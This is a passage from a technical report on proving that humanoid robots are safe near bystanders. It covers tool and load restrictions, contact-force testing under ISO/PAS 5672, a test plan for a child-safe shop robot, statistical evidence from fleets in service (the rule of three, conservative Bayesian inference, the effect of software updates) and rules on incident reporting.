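A safety case can use four kinds of measure against these harms: restricting the tool or load, barring the robot from a place, sensing, and relying on the model's judgement. The first two are easier to support with evidence because they apply whether or not the robot recognises the danger. The next table shows which measure could support the main claim for each harm, and what would still depend on sensing or the model.

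| Harm | Measure that could carry the claim | What remains for sensing or the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from a knife | Restricted tool: a gripper that cannot hold a blade | Recognising broken glass inside a package |
| Scald | Restricted load: sealed or lukewarm drinks only | Refusing an open cup of tea from a customer |
| Dropped load | Restricted load: light, soft goods on low shelves | Checking that nobody is underneath |
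| Toxic fumes | Restricted load: incompatible chemicals stay out of reach | Recognising unfamiliar products |
| Blocked exit | Barred place: doorways and escape routes | Moving aside when an alarm sounds |
| Tripping | Sensing, helped by a tall, brightly coloured body | Noticing someone who is walking backwards |
| Startling someone on stairs | Barred place: stairs and landings | Avoiding sudden movements near ladders |

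Tripping is the weak point in this list, because a robot that works among customers has to stop somewhere, and someone can fall over it wherever it stops. Making the robot tall enough to notice helps, but the higher centre of gravity makes it easier to tip over. When Digit 5 sits down, it is lower and harder to notice, and it may be in an escape route.

Restrictions need enforcement too. A line in the robot's map that keeps it away from the stairs is a software setting, and an update could delete it. Wheels that cannot climb a step physically prevent the robot from going up the stairs, but they do not stop it from rolling down. A gate or a raised sill at the top would prevent that.

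The same applies to tools. Claims Journal reports that Digit 5 can carry a paddle, a pincher, a claw or a five-fingered hand. Paddles that stop 10 cm apart cannot pick up a kitchen knife, but a five-fingered hand presumably can, so a claim about knives has to specify the tool. This would be easy to inspect at present, but Ticong reports that Agility plans for the robot to change its own tools in the near future. A software command could then also make the robot fit any five-fingered hand within its reach, so the restriction would hold only if staff locked that hand away.

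For a pharmacy with a fixed list of products, restrictions could cover most of these harms. They would cover fewer in a home, because families own knives, kettles and bleach and will want the robot's help with them. Much of the safety claim would then depend on the model's judgement, and benchmarks such as RoboRisk show how often that judgement is wrong.

### Is a safe robot too weak to be useful?

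The most common objection to strict physical limits is that they rule out useful work. This is true of nursing and most warehouse work, but not of many jobs in shops. The difference is the weight of the load. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, two paddles can hold a load whose weight equals the force each paddle applies. A robot could therefore hold 6.6 kg within the 65 N limit for the face, or 2.2 kg within the 22 N limit in ISO's 2025 draft. Either is enough for most boxes of medicine, but neither is enough for six large bottles of water, which weigh 9 kg, or for any patient other than a baby.

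Agility keeps its robots strong and adds sensing. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg (in a report carried by Claims Journal) that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres. This is a good argument against fences, but it does not show that the robots need to lift 23 kg near people. Fauna Robotics instead built a weaker robot, Sprout, whose arms can hold only 1.1 kg indefinitely. So far it sells Sprout mainly to developers.

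Diez also argues that the way into homes is through industry, where a company can first gather evidence among trained workers. That order makes sense for finding faults in the hardware and the controller. It is less helpful for testing detection, because a robot can work in a warehouse for years without meeting a toddler.

Even with sensing, strength still conflicts with usefulness, because a robot that stops for people gets less done where there are many of them. If someone passes every two minutes and each stop lasts 20 seconds, the robot loses a sixth of its working time. If someone passes every 30 seconds, as in a busy shop, it loses two-thirds. At that rate, a robot scheduled for Agility's target of more than 20 working hours a day would spend most of them stopped. Strong robots with good sensing therefore suit places where people appear only occasionally.

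A weak robot can sometimes do heavy work with equipment such as a trolley. On a smooth, level floor, about 15 N keeps a 100 kg trolley rolling, so even a robot within the strictest force limit could move it. The trolley then becomes the hazard. In the collision model, a trolley moving at 0.5 m/s would hit a toddler's head with roughly 1,900 N if the head were against a wall, and the robot would be too weak to stop the trolley quickly. The safety case would have to treat the trolley as part of the robot, and the trolley would need a brake.

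A shop can also restrict the robot's use of higher force to times when customers are absent. During opening hours, a safety-rated limit holds the robot to a low force. After closing, a member of staff turns a key that lifts the limit, and a switch on the door stops the robot if anyone comes in. Testing a key and a door switch is much easier than showing that a camera recognises every child, but someone still has to walk through the shop to check that no customers remain before turning the key.

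## Testing a robot design against its claimed limits

Most of the forces in the previous sections come from formulas, but Premise 6 requires tests on the robot itself, which industrial robots need anyway. *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires physical measurements of contact force and pressure. Engineers may use simulation to find where a collision could happen, but not to replace these measurements.

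### How engineers measure a contact

The usual instrument imitates flesh with a rubber pad on a spring-backed plate. When the robot hits the pad, the plate compresses the spring, and a sensor behind the spring records the force. A film on top of the pad records the highest pressure at each point. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021), a protocol from an EU-funded robot-safety project, lists the spring and pad for each part of the body. It specifies a 150 N/mm spring behind 7 mm of hard rubber for the skull, a 25 N/mm spring behind the same rubber for the chest, and a 10 N/mm spring behind 21 mm of soft rubber for the belly. The list has no values for children.

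Changing springs is a nuisance, and DGUV's *Development and evaluation of a metrological concept for collaborative robots* notes that companies often use only the two stiffest and so misjudge the hazard.

The standard procedure is ISO/PAS 5672, *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* (2023). The engineer sets up the robot as it will be used, drives it into a force and pressure measuring instrument, analyses the readings and compares them with the contact limits. The robot fails if any reading exceeds its limit. The engineer repeats the whole procedure after any modification.

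ISO distinguishes four types of contact. If the body part can move away, a fast contact is an impact and a slow one is a push. If the body part is trapped, a fast contact is a crush and a slow one is a pinch. A body part counts as free to move only if the nearest fixed object is at least 50 cm away. Someone browsing a shelf in a narrow aisle is closer to the shelf than that, so a shop robot mostly needs tests for crushes and pinches.

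A safety case for bystanders should include pushes, because a steady push of about 16 N can tip over a small child. ISO normally requires no test for pushes because it assumes that the person can easily get away, which is reasonable for a worker.

For clamping, the engineer bolts the instrument to a rigid frame and reads the force directly. A free head would recoil, so a blow measured on the same frame gives too high a value. COVR corrects it with two formulas:

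m_R = 2FT / (πv) and F_free = F √(m_H / (m_H + m_R)).

F is the measured peak force, T the time from first touch to the peak, v the robot's speed and m_H the mass of the body part. The first formula gives the robot's effective mass from the measurements, and the second applies the collision model to a body part that can move. A 2 kg robot hand moving at 1 m/s produces a measured peak force of about 550 N, reached 5.7 milliseconds after first touch. For the 4.4 kg head in ISO/TS 15066, the corrected force is about 450 N.

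COVR assumes a 10 kg head, which gives 500 N. The choice of head mass matters more for a 60 kg robot, because the corrected force is about 1,130 N with the heavier head and 780 N with the lighter one. The safety case has to include the head mass used. An engineer can also avoid the correction by hanging the instrument on a pendulum, which Hartmann and colleagues consider closer to how a body recoils.

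### How far to trust a reading

*Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) tested three commercial instruments with identical blows. Their peak readings differed by about 5% on average and by up to 10%. In fast movements, the instrument with the heaviest moving plate overshot by 10 to 25%. This errs on the safe side, but Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that standard instruments underestimate blows shorter than about 10 milliseconds. A 1 kg hand stays in contact with the skull spring for only 8 milliseconds, so light arms, which protect people best, are the hardest to measure.

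Pressure film is too stiff to wrap around a sharp edge, so it bulges and shows pressures that would not occur on skin.

Readings from a single instrument can also vary widely. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports an average clamping force of 98 N with a standard deviation of 44 N, against a limit of 140 N, and concludes that its method is safe. But if the readings follow a normal distribution, about one in six exceeds the limit. The paper attributes the scatter to small differences in alignment and in the timing of the stop command, both of which would also vary in a real accident. A pass criterion should therefore apply to the highest reading, as COVR's does, and not to the average. But COVR requires only three repeats, and a robot with this distribution of readings would pass 57% of the time.

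### Dummies and computer models of the body

The instrument measures only one contact in one direction, so testers need a crash-test dummy to find out how sharply a head accelerates, how far a neck bends or what happens when the person hits the floor. ISO/PAS 5672 excludes falls.

Sensors inside a dummy can reveal differences in injury risk that a force sensor alone would miss. In Paez-Granados and Billard's child-dummy tests, the lighter and heavier robots hit the chest with almost the same peak force at the highest speed. But the lighter robot compressed the chest by 23.4 mm and the heavier one by 27.6 mm, which is why the estimated risk of serious injury was so much higher for the heavier robot.

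Manufacturers design test dummies for car crashes. *Development and Validation of Dummies and Human Models Used in Crash Test* sorts them into types for frontal, side and rear impacts, but a falling humanoid would hit a bystander partly from above. *Impact analysis assessment of UAS collision with a human body*, a study of drone impacts, reports that the neck of the most common adult dummy is two to four times stiffer than a cadaver's when the dummy is dropped on its head. This dummy would therefore probably overstate the load a falling robot puts on a person's neck.

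A computer model of the body can account for injuries that a dummy has no sensors to detect. *Dynamic Human Body Models in Vehicle Safety* (2023) describes models that divide the body into many small elements and predict damage to bones, connective tissue and internal organs. One of them, VIVA+, has average female and average male versions. Many of these models treat the muscles as inactive, so they cannot show whether someone would brace or step back. The models are most useful for choosing which crash tests to run and for estimating organ damage afterwards.

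### Too many postures to test

Testing a humanoid with 30 joints at five positions per joint would involve 5³⁰ postures, or about 10²¹. At one posture per second, testing them all would take 30 trillion years. Five positions per joint are also too few. In the two-rod arm described earlier, the effective mass along the forearm rises from 5 to 34 kg as the elbow straightens from 30 to 10 degrees, and tests at only five elbow positions could miss that increase.

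COVR avoids the problem by testing the points on the robot's programmed path where contact is most likely. This works for a factory arm that repeats the same movement all day, although any change to the program requires a new test. A robot controlled by an AI model has no fixed path, so the engineer has to look for the worst case.

Testing starts with a calculation that covers every posture at once. In the collision model, a blow to a free head cannot exceed about 810 N at 1 m/s, however heavy the robot is. If no part of the robot can move faster than 0.16 m/s, every such blow stays below the skull limit of 130 N, and the engineer doesn't need to search for the worst posture for that hazard. Clamping force cannot exceed the joint's peak torque divided by the shortest lever arm. The larger motors in the humanoid that Wang and colleagues padded peak at 145 newton-metres, enough to press with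 290 N half a metre from the joint. The calculation would therefore rule out a claimed limit of 140 N for such a joint before anyone built a test rig.

Most robots move faster than 0.16 m/s, so the next step is a computer search for the posture, direction and speed that give the greatest force. The program divides the range of postures into blocks and calculates an upper bound on the force in each. If the bound is lower than a force already found elsewhere, the program discards the whole block, which may contain billions of postures. Otherwise it splits the block and calculates a bound for each part.

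The engineer can simplify the search by treating one arm at a time. Seven joints at five positions each give only 78,125 postures, so the program can use a much finer grid. To account for the rest of the body, the program treats the torso as fixed, which can only raise the arm's effective mass, and adds the torso's top speed to the hand's. The test also requires working out where people could be. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) does this with simulated people that search for ways to get hurt.

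The engineer then measures the force at the worst postures the search found and at nearby ones. If the readings exceed the predictions, the model is wrong and the true maximum may be at a different posture.

Good agreement at the maximum could still be luck, so the engineer also writes down predictions for randomly chosen postures before measuring them. If the reading is no higher than the prediction plus a stated margin at all 59 random postures, the engineer can be 95% confident that the same holds for at least 95% of postures. The remaining postures could include a dangerous one, so the engineer also needs the measurements around the predicted maximum.

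The simple model often fails this check. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* compares its predictions with measurements from 2,250 collisions on three robot arms. The predictions improved when the model included the stiffness and thickness of the robot's padding, but the researchers still call on-site measurement indispensable.

### A test plan for one humanoid

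Suppose a maker wants to sell a walking humanoid for shops where children may be present. The robot is 1.2 m tall, weighs 25 kg and carries up to 1.5 kg between two paddles. The maker claims that any contact stays within the values ISO's 2025 draft gives for painless contact, which are 44 N and 56 N/cm² for brief contact and 22 N and 28 N/cm² for lasting contact.

The pass mark has to be lower than the claim because the instrument may read low. ISO/PAS 5672 allows a spring up to 25% softer than the reference, which lowers the peak force of a blow by about 13%. Differences between instruments could add another 10% error. With both errors, the true force could be 27% higher than the reading, so the plan sets the pass mark at three-quarters of each claimed value.

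| Test | What the engineer does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled software limits | Removes every ordinary speed, torque and grip setting and commands full output, including rhythmic swings that load any springs | No joint exceeds the speed or torque used in the calculation |
| Powered blows | Hits the instrument ten times from each of the worst postures | Highest reading 33 N and 42 N/cm² |
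| Clamping | Closes every gap on the instrument and presses it against a wall at full torque | 33 N and 42 N/cm² in the first half-second, then 16 N and 21 N/cm² |
| Pushing | Pushes a free-standing 15 kg figure with a child's height and foot length | The figure stays upright |
| Load in the hand | Repeats the blows with the heaviest, longest and hardest-edged permitted items | Same as for powered blows |
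| Power loss | Holds the robot up with a rope and cuts the battery while it reaches, grips and carries | A dropping arm gives at most 33 N; the paddles keep hold of the load but press with at most 16 N |
| Falls | Cuts the power at four points in a step, with arms folded and stretched out, beside a standing and a seated child dummy | Head injury criterion below 500; at most a 5% risk of serious neck or chest injury |
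| Worn parts | Repeats the blows, clamping and falls with padding, clutches and brakes at the end of their service life | Same as with new parts |

The engineer also runs the blow, clamping and pushing tests with the ordinary software settings removed. COVR likewise tells testers to switch off every protection that is not safety-rated, and to test at the robot's top speed if it has no safety-rated limit on contact energy. If the maker's safety case relies on a safety-rated limit, the engineer should leave that limit on, but unplug its sensors one by one and check that the robot stops.

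The load test matters more than it may seem, because putting a 2 kg box in a 1 kg hand raises the force on a free head by almost half at the same speed. The power-loss test involves a conflict, because paddles that keep gripping a box when the power fails would also keep gripping a trapped finger. At 16 N per side and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the paddles can hold 1.6 kg, just enough for this robot's load. With a heavier payload, the maker would have to choose between dropping the box and squeezing the finger too hard.

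The fall test uses a weaker criterion because no humanoid of this size could meet the contact limits when toppling onto a head. In the rod model, the top of the robot hits a standing toddler at about 2.7 m/s and a child sitting on the floor at about 4.2 m/s. Paez-Granados and Billard's heavier robot exceeded a head injury criterion of 500 at 3.1 m/s, so this robot is more likely to fail with the seated dummy than with the standing one. Even a robot that passes could have a 5% risk of causing serious head injury per fall. That risk is defensible only if such falls are very rare, which a test rig cannot establish.

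With three repeats, the fall test alone needs 48 falls. The padded humanoid in Wang and colleagues' study withstood a little over 30, so the maker should expect to use up at least one robot.

### From the prototype to every robot sold

A passing result applies only to the robot that was tested. Other units will have slightly faster motors or harder padding, so the engineer has to combine these tolerances. If joint speeds vary by up to 5% and contact stiffness by up to 10%, a unit can hit with 10% more force than the prototype. To keep every unit below 33 N, the force measured on the prototype should be no more than 30 N.

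The maker can check this estimate by testing a sample. If the tests record only pass or fail, 299 robots must all pass to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of production would pass. Recording the actual forces can require far fewer robots. If ten robots average 28 N with a standard deviation of 1 N, standard tolerance tables give the same confidence that at least 99% of units stay below 32 N. This calculation assumes that the forces follow a normal distribution and that production does not change.

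Even then, 1% of a fleet of 10,000 is 100 robots, so each unit needs a short check at the end of the production line. A worker can weigh it, measure the top speed and peak torque of each joint, confirm the end stops and compare the safety controller's settings with the approved version. One standard blow against an instrument would catch many remaining errors, such as a missing pad. In the pendulum tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, repeated readings on one instrument typically varied by no more than 1.4%, so a 5% change in force should be detectable. Padding is easier to test in batches, for example with the drop test Wang and colleagues used, based on the protective clothing standard EN 1621-1.

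After a hardware change, the maker has to repeat every test that the change could affect. New padding means repeating the blow and fall tests. A different motor, driver or gear ratio means redoing the calculation, because the worst posture may have changed. If only the AI model changes, the maker doesn't have to retest the limits that held with the software settings removed.

### What existing programmes test

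No public programme yet covers the whole plan. In June 2023 the standards organisation ASTM began work on *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots*. Its technical contact, Bowen Weng, told ASTM that the aim is to measure how well a robot keeps "walking without falling-over". Such a test would help estimate how often a robot falls when someone bumps into it, but not how hard it lands on them. In September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* still listed this proposal and no finished standard.

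The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a broader set of tests in April 2026. The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) quotes ASTM's Aaron Prather, who calls it the first standardised benchmark for humanoids since a 2015 competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency. NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* covers walking, handling objects, doing both together and working in confined spaces. Its outline includes no test of contact force or falls. Makers may run the tests themselves or have NIST or a regional test centre run them. NIST plans to publish combined results, so a shop owner may not be able to look up a particular robot's results.

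This division of labour is partly deliberate. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather ranks stability as the top safety concern for humanoids and proposes that ASTM, NIST and IEEE define how to measure it, while ISO and national standards bodies set the safety requirements.

Public trials of other service robots have only partly tested safety. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes plans for trials in a library, a park and a pedestrian underpass. The planners all agreed to check that each robot had a working emergency stop. They dropped electrical tests as impractical during an event, and judged the library robot's collision risk minimal because it was not expected to move.

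A maker can already buy some of the measurements in the plan. The Danish Technological Institute sends a specialist to test robot arms under ISO/PAS 5672 and to measure the clamping force and braking distance of mobile robots (*Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*). This would cover most of the blow and clamping tests for a humanoid. The maker would have to hire a car-crash laboratory for the fall tests and agree on a method with it, because ISO/PAS 5672 has no method for falls.

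## What a fleet in service can prove

A test rig cannot show how often robots in shops fall on children, or reveal hazards that nobody thought to test for. To complete premise 6, the safety case needs a record of robots working near people.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has worked near people for n hours without seriously injuring anyone. The robots may be safe, or the fleet may have been lucky. If serious injuries happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in n hours is

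e^(−λn).

The probability of no injuries falls to 5% when λn equals ln 20, almost exactly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the fleet would have had at least a 95% chance of injuring someone. Engineers therefore take 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate, and call this the rule of three.

A fleet needs thirty million injury-free hours near people to show that it meets a target of one serious injury in ten million hours. The table converts this into calendar time for robots that work ten hours every day.

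| Fleet | Someone nearby all ten hours | Someone nearby for one hour a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 robots | 82 years | 820 years |
| 5,000 robots | 20 months | 16 years |
| 50,000 robots | 2 months | 20 months |

The largest fleet in the table has about as many robots as Counterpoint expects all humanoid makers to ship in 2026. The target is not especially strict, since 50,000 robots operating at exactly that rate, with people nearby all day, would seriously injure about 18 people a year.

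A good robot can easily fail this test. A robot twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a serious injury. To have a 90% chance, it would have to be about 28 times as safe. A single serious injury raises the requirement from 30 million to 47 million hours.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula weights every hour near people equally, although some people are much easier to injure. If 1% of the thirty million hours were near children, the record contains only 300,000 such hours. The upper bound for children is then one serious injury in 100,000 hours, a hundred times higher than the bound for everyone together.

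Injuries are not independent either, because robots that run the same model share its mistakes. A fleet of 50,000 could finish its thirty million hours in two summer months, before encountering Halloween costumes, wet winter floors or Christmas crowds. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes how to include doubts about independence in the calculation and check how much they weaken the claim.

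The operator also has to hear about every injury. A customer may leave with a sore wrist and find out the next day that it is broken. If the operator hears about only half the injuries, the fleet needs sixty million hours without a reported injury to support the same claim.

The most damaging assumption is that the robot stays the same while the fleet collects its hours. In five months, 5,000 robots with people nearby all day collect about 7.5 million hours, a quarter of what they need, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 was due to last less than five months.

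### From flight software to driverless taxis

Aircraft engineers have also faced this problem. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single unit would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

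The robot target is a thousand times less strict than Butler and Finelli's example, and a robot maker may have thousands of units in service. It is therefore possible to demonstrate that a large fleet meets the target, but not that a prototype does.

Even if a maker fixes every fault it finds, the improving trend may be of little use as evidence, because the remaining faults can take too long to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the reliability target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

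*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. Estimating a robot's serious-injury rate as precisely would take 960 million hours and 96 serious injuries if the robot were at the target rate.

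Kalra and Paddock were more optimistic about injuries than about deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate an acceptable injury rate.

The record since then supports them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. The reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, who are bystanders to a taxi, was 93%. Waymo still makes no separate claim about deaths because it has not driven far enough.

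An independent study found similar results with less data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS, the insurance industry's research institute, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes.

These results show that a large fleet can establish a large difference in the rate of a fairly common harm. A robot maker would find it harder to do the same. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's whole record is about 11 million hours, roughly a third of the 30 million in the robot target. Waymo can also compare its cars with human drivers, because the authorities record their crashes and mileage. To make the same comparison for a shop robot, its maker would need to know how many customers human shelf stackers injure per hour of work.

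Humanoid robots have spent little time in service so far. Even if all of Agility's 65,000 hours had been near people and free of injuries, they would only support an upper bound of about one serious injury per 22,000 hours.

### What confidence before deployment is worth

The rule of three does not use what engineers knew about the robot before it started work. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible injury rate before the fleet record begins. But nobody can justify every probability in the prior, and when the record contains no injuries, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape.

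*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one belief, for instance 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than an engineering goal. Many probability curves fit that belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the engineering goal and p the rate the assessor wants to claim. With no injuries in n hours, the worst curve puts a probability of θ on the rate ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. The confidence in the claim is then

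C = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)),

and solving for n gives the hours required:

n = [ln(C / (1 − C)) − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (p − ε).

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate. With 90% prior confidence that the fleet meets that goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough to support a claim of parity with human drivers, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's analysis. If prior confidence is only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. The next table applies the formula to the robot target, with an engineering goal of one serious injury in a billion hours.

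| Prior confidence in the goal | Injury-free hours needed | Time for 5,000 robots with people nearby all day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 million | 5 months |
| 50% | 30 million | 20 months |
| 10% | 52 million | Almost 3 years |

For a claim of about four deaths per billion miles, one death in the record raises the method's requirement to 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. In the same case, a standard Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely needs 1.15 billion miles. After a death, the worst curve is one in which a good design would almost never kill anyone, so that death counts heavily against the belief that the design is good.

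### Whether a physical limit supplies that confidence

Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. A physical limit is even simpler. If the strongest blow the motors can deliver is below the contact limit, and that limit is low enough for children and frail people, there is good reason to expect few serious injuries from powered contact.

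But the target covers serious injuries from every cause. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident about powered contact and 60% confident about falls, dropped objects and everything else. The confidence that both beliefs are true could be as low as 55%, and the fleet would then need about 28 million hours, almost as many as under the rule of three. Raising the 60% to 95% would bring the joint confidence to at least 90% and reduce the hours needed to 7.5 million. For this robot, work on falls would shorten the demonstration far more than fitting weaker motors would.

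The maker could instead limit the claim to powered contact. With 95% prior confidence, the formula then requires no hours, so the result depends heavily on that prior. Zhao and colleagues propose checking it against how many similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be free of safety faults. Humanoids have not worked among the public long enough to provide much of that record, so a cautious reviewer would probably accept only a prior confidence below 95%.

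### What survives an update

Zhao and colleagues also worked out how much an old version's record counts as evidence after a change. The assessor also states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table starts from an old version that has just met its target with 90% prior confidence. The car figures are from Zhao and colleagues, and the robot figures come from applying their formula to the robot target.

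| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further hours for the robot | Time for 5,000 robots with people nearby all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 2.1 million | 6 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | 19 million | Just over a year |

A maker that replaces its model every five months would never complete the last row.

A physical limit has a clear advantage over a record of good behaviour when the robot's AI model is updated. An engineer can be almost certain that the update has not made the robot's hardest possible blow any harder, but nobody can be nearly as sure that the robot will behave at least as carefully around children as it did before, because the evidence on release day is mostly benchmark scores.

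Research on replacement systems reaches similar conclusions. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, observe that engineers have long used the failure history of older mechanical systems to assess new ones, but that software makes this harder. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, find that evidence from operation before a change can add substantially to confidence afterwards, especially while the new version has little operating experience. How much it adds depends on the strength of the analysis showing that the change did no harm, and for a physical limit that analysis can be short.

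The advantage applies to the severity of a blow but not its frequency. Suppose one bump in ten million seriously injures someone despite the limit, perhaps because a frail man loses his balance. A new model that bumps into people ten times as often will cause ten times as many of these injuries. If the update changes the walking program, the record of falls must also start again.

Driverless-car companies also have this problem. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. It relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is ready.

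### Growing a fleet in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose expanding a fleet gradually, so that each period of safe operation supports the next increase. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would accept less confidence at launch if the maker has tested and engineered the vehicle well and commits to strict monitoring in service.

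Both approaches expose people to the machine before the record is long enough to show that it is safe. A hundred robots working near people for ten hours a day collect 90,000 hours in three months. If nobody is hurt, the upper bound on the rate of serious injury is one in 30,000 hours. If the fleet then grows to 5,000 robots, it collects 50,000 hours a day, so the record alone could not rule out more than one serious injury a day. Physical limits are most valuable at this stage because they protect people as soon as the robots start work.

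### What each robot should record

Serious injuries are too rare for a small fleet's record to show much about their rate, but harmless contacts are common, and each one tests the claimed force limit. If 100 robots each touch someone once a day, they record 36,500 contacts in a year. If none exceeds the limit, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one contact in 12,000 does. The same fleet would need 82 years to show that it meets the injury target.

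This works only if the robot measures the force properly. A blow to the head can peak in about 5 milliseconds, so a sensor that takes 100 readings a second could miss the peak. It may also miss very light contacts, but that matters less.

| Record | Details to keep | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hours near people | Distance, type of place, whether children were present | The number of hours in every rate |
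| Contacts | Peak force, duration, body region, whether the part was trapped | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Falls | Cause, direction, distance to the nearest person | Premise 3 |
| Near misses | Closest distance, robot's speed, what prevented contact | Sensing and judgement |
| Trips of protective limits | Which limit, the command that triggered it, whether it worked | Premise 4, and how often the model commands something dangerous |
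| Configuration | Motors, padding, tools and software version | Which earlier hours still count |

Recording the details of each failure is worth the trouble. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a driverless car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, and the paper shows that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A robot log that records only "four contacts" has the same defect, since these could be four brushed sleeves or four blows to the head.

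Trips of protective limits need careful interpretation, because when a robot stops and nobody is hurt, the stop may have prevented an injury or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors use data logged before an intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, so a robot should save the last few seconds of data before every trip.

Erikk Cass of iMerit thinks humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems for learning from failures, according to *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026). His company has an interest in making this claim because it sells data services.

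### Public incidents and the duty to report them

The public learns about humanoid accidents mainly from videos and news reports. In February 2025, a video from a festival in China showed a Unitree H1 that appeared to lunge at spectators behind a barrier before staff pulled it back. At a half-marathon in Beijing that April, a robot ran into a railing soon after the start and its operator fell over. Wen's collection of accidents adds many more examples. None of these sources gives the hours robots spent near people, so they cannot be used to calculate an injury rate.

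Existing reporting duties cover only some of the injuries. American employers must tell the workplace-safety agency within eight hours if a worker dies, and within 24 hours if one is admitted to hospital or loses a limb or an eye, but the duty does not cover customers. In Britain, a business must report an accident connected with its work if a member of the public goes straight to hospital for treatment. The European Union requires makers of consumer products to report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health. That requirement would cover a home robot more clearly than one a shop uses. These rules do not require anyone to report near misses or hours of operation.

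American rules require driverless-car companies to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, but not for its competitors. IIHS also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports, and judged that only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. A reporting rule for robots would therefore need to define which contacts must be reported, and also require a record of the hours each hardware and software version operates near people. Until a regulator writes such a rule, a shop can require the same records in its contract with the robot's maker.

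## Rules that already limit machines by mass, speed and energy

Regulators have already accepted safety arguments based on physical limits for drones, delivery robots and weak industrial arms. Their rules rarely require a full safety case. More often they require a conformity test, which checks the machine against requirements the regulator has already set, and some rules require neither a safety case nor a test.

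### American drones over people

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2025) sorts small drones that fly over people into four categories. A Category 1 drone may weigh at most 0.55 pounds (250 g), including everything attached to it. A Category 2 drone must not cause an injury as severe as one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of kinetic energy. For Category 3, the threshold is 25 foot-pounds (34 joules). Drones in these three categories may not have exposed rotating parts that would cut skin on impact. Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate.

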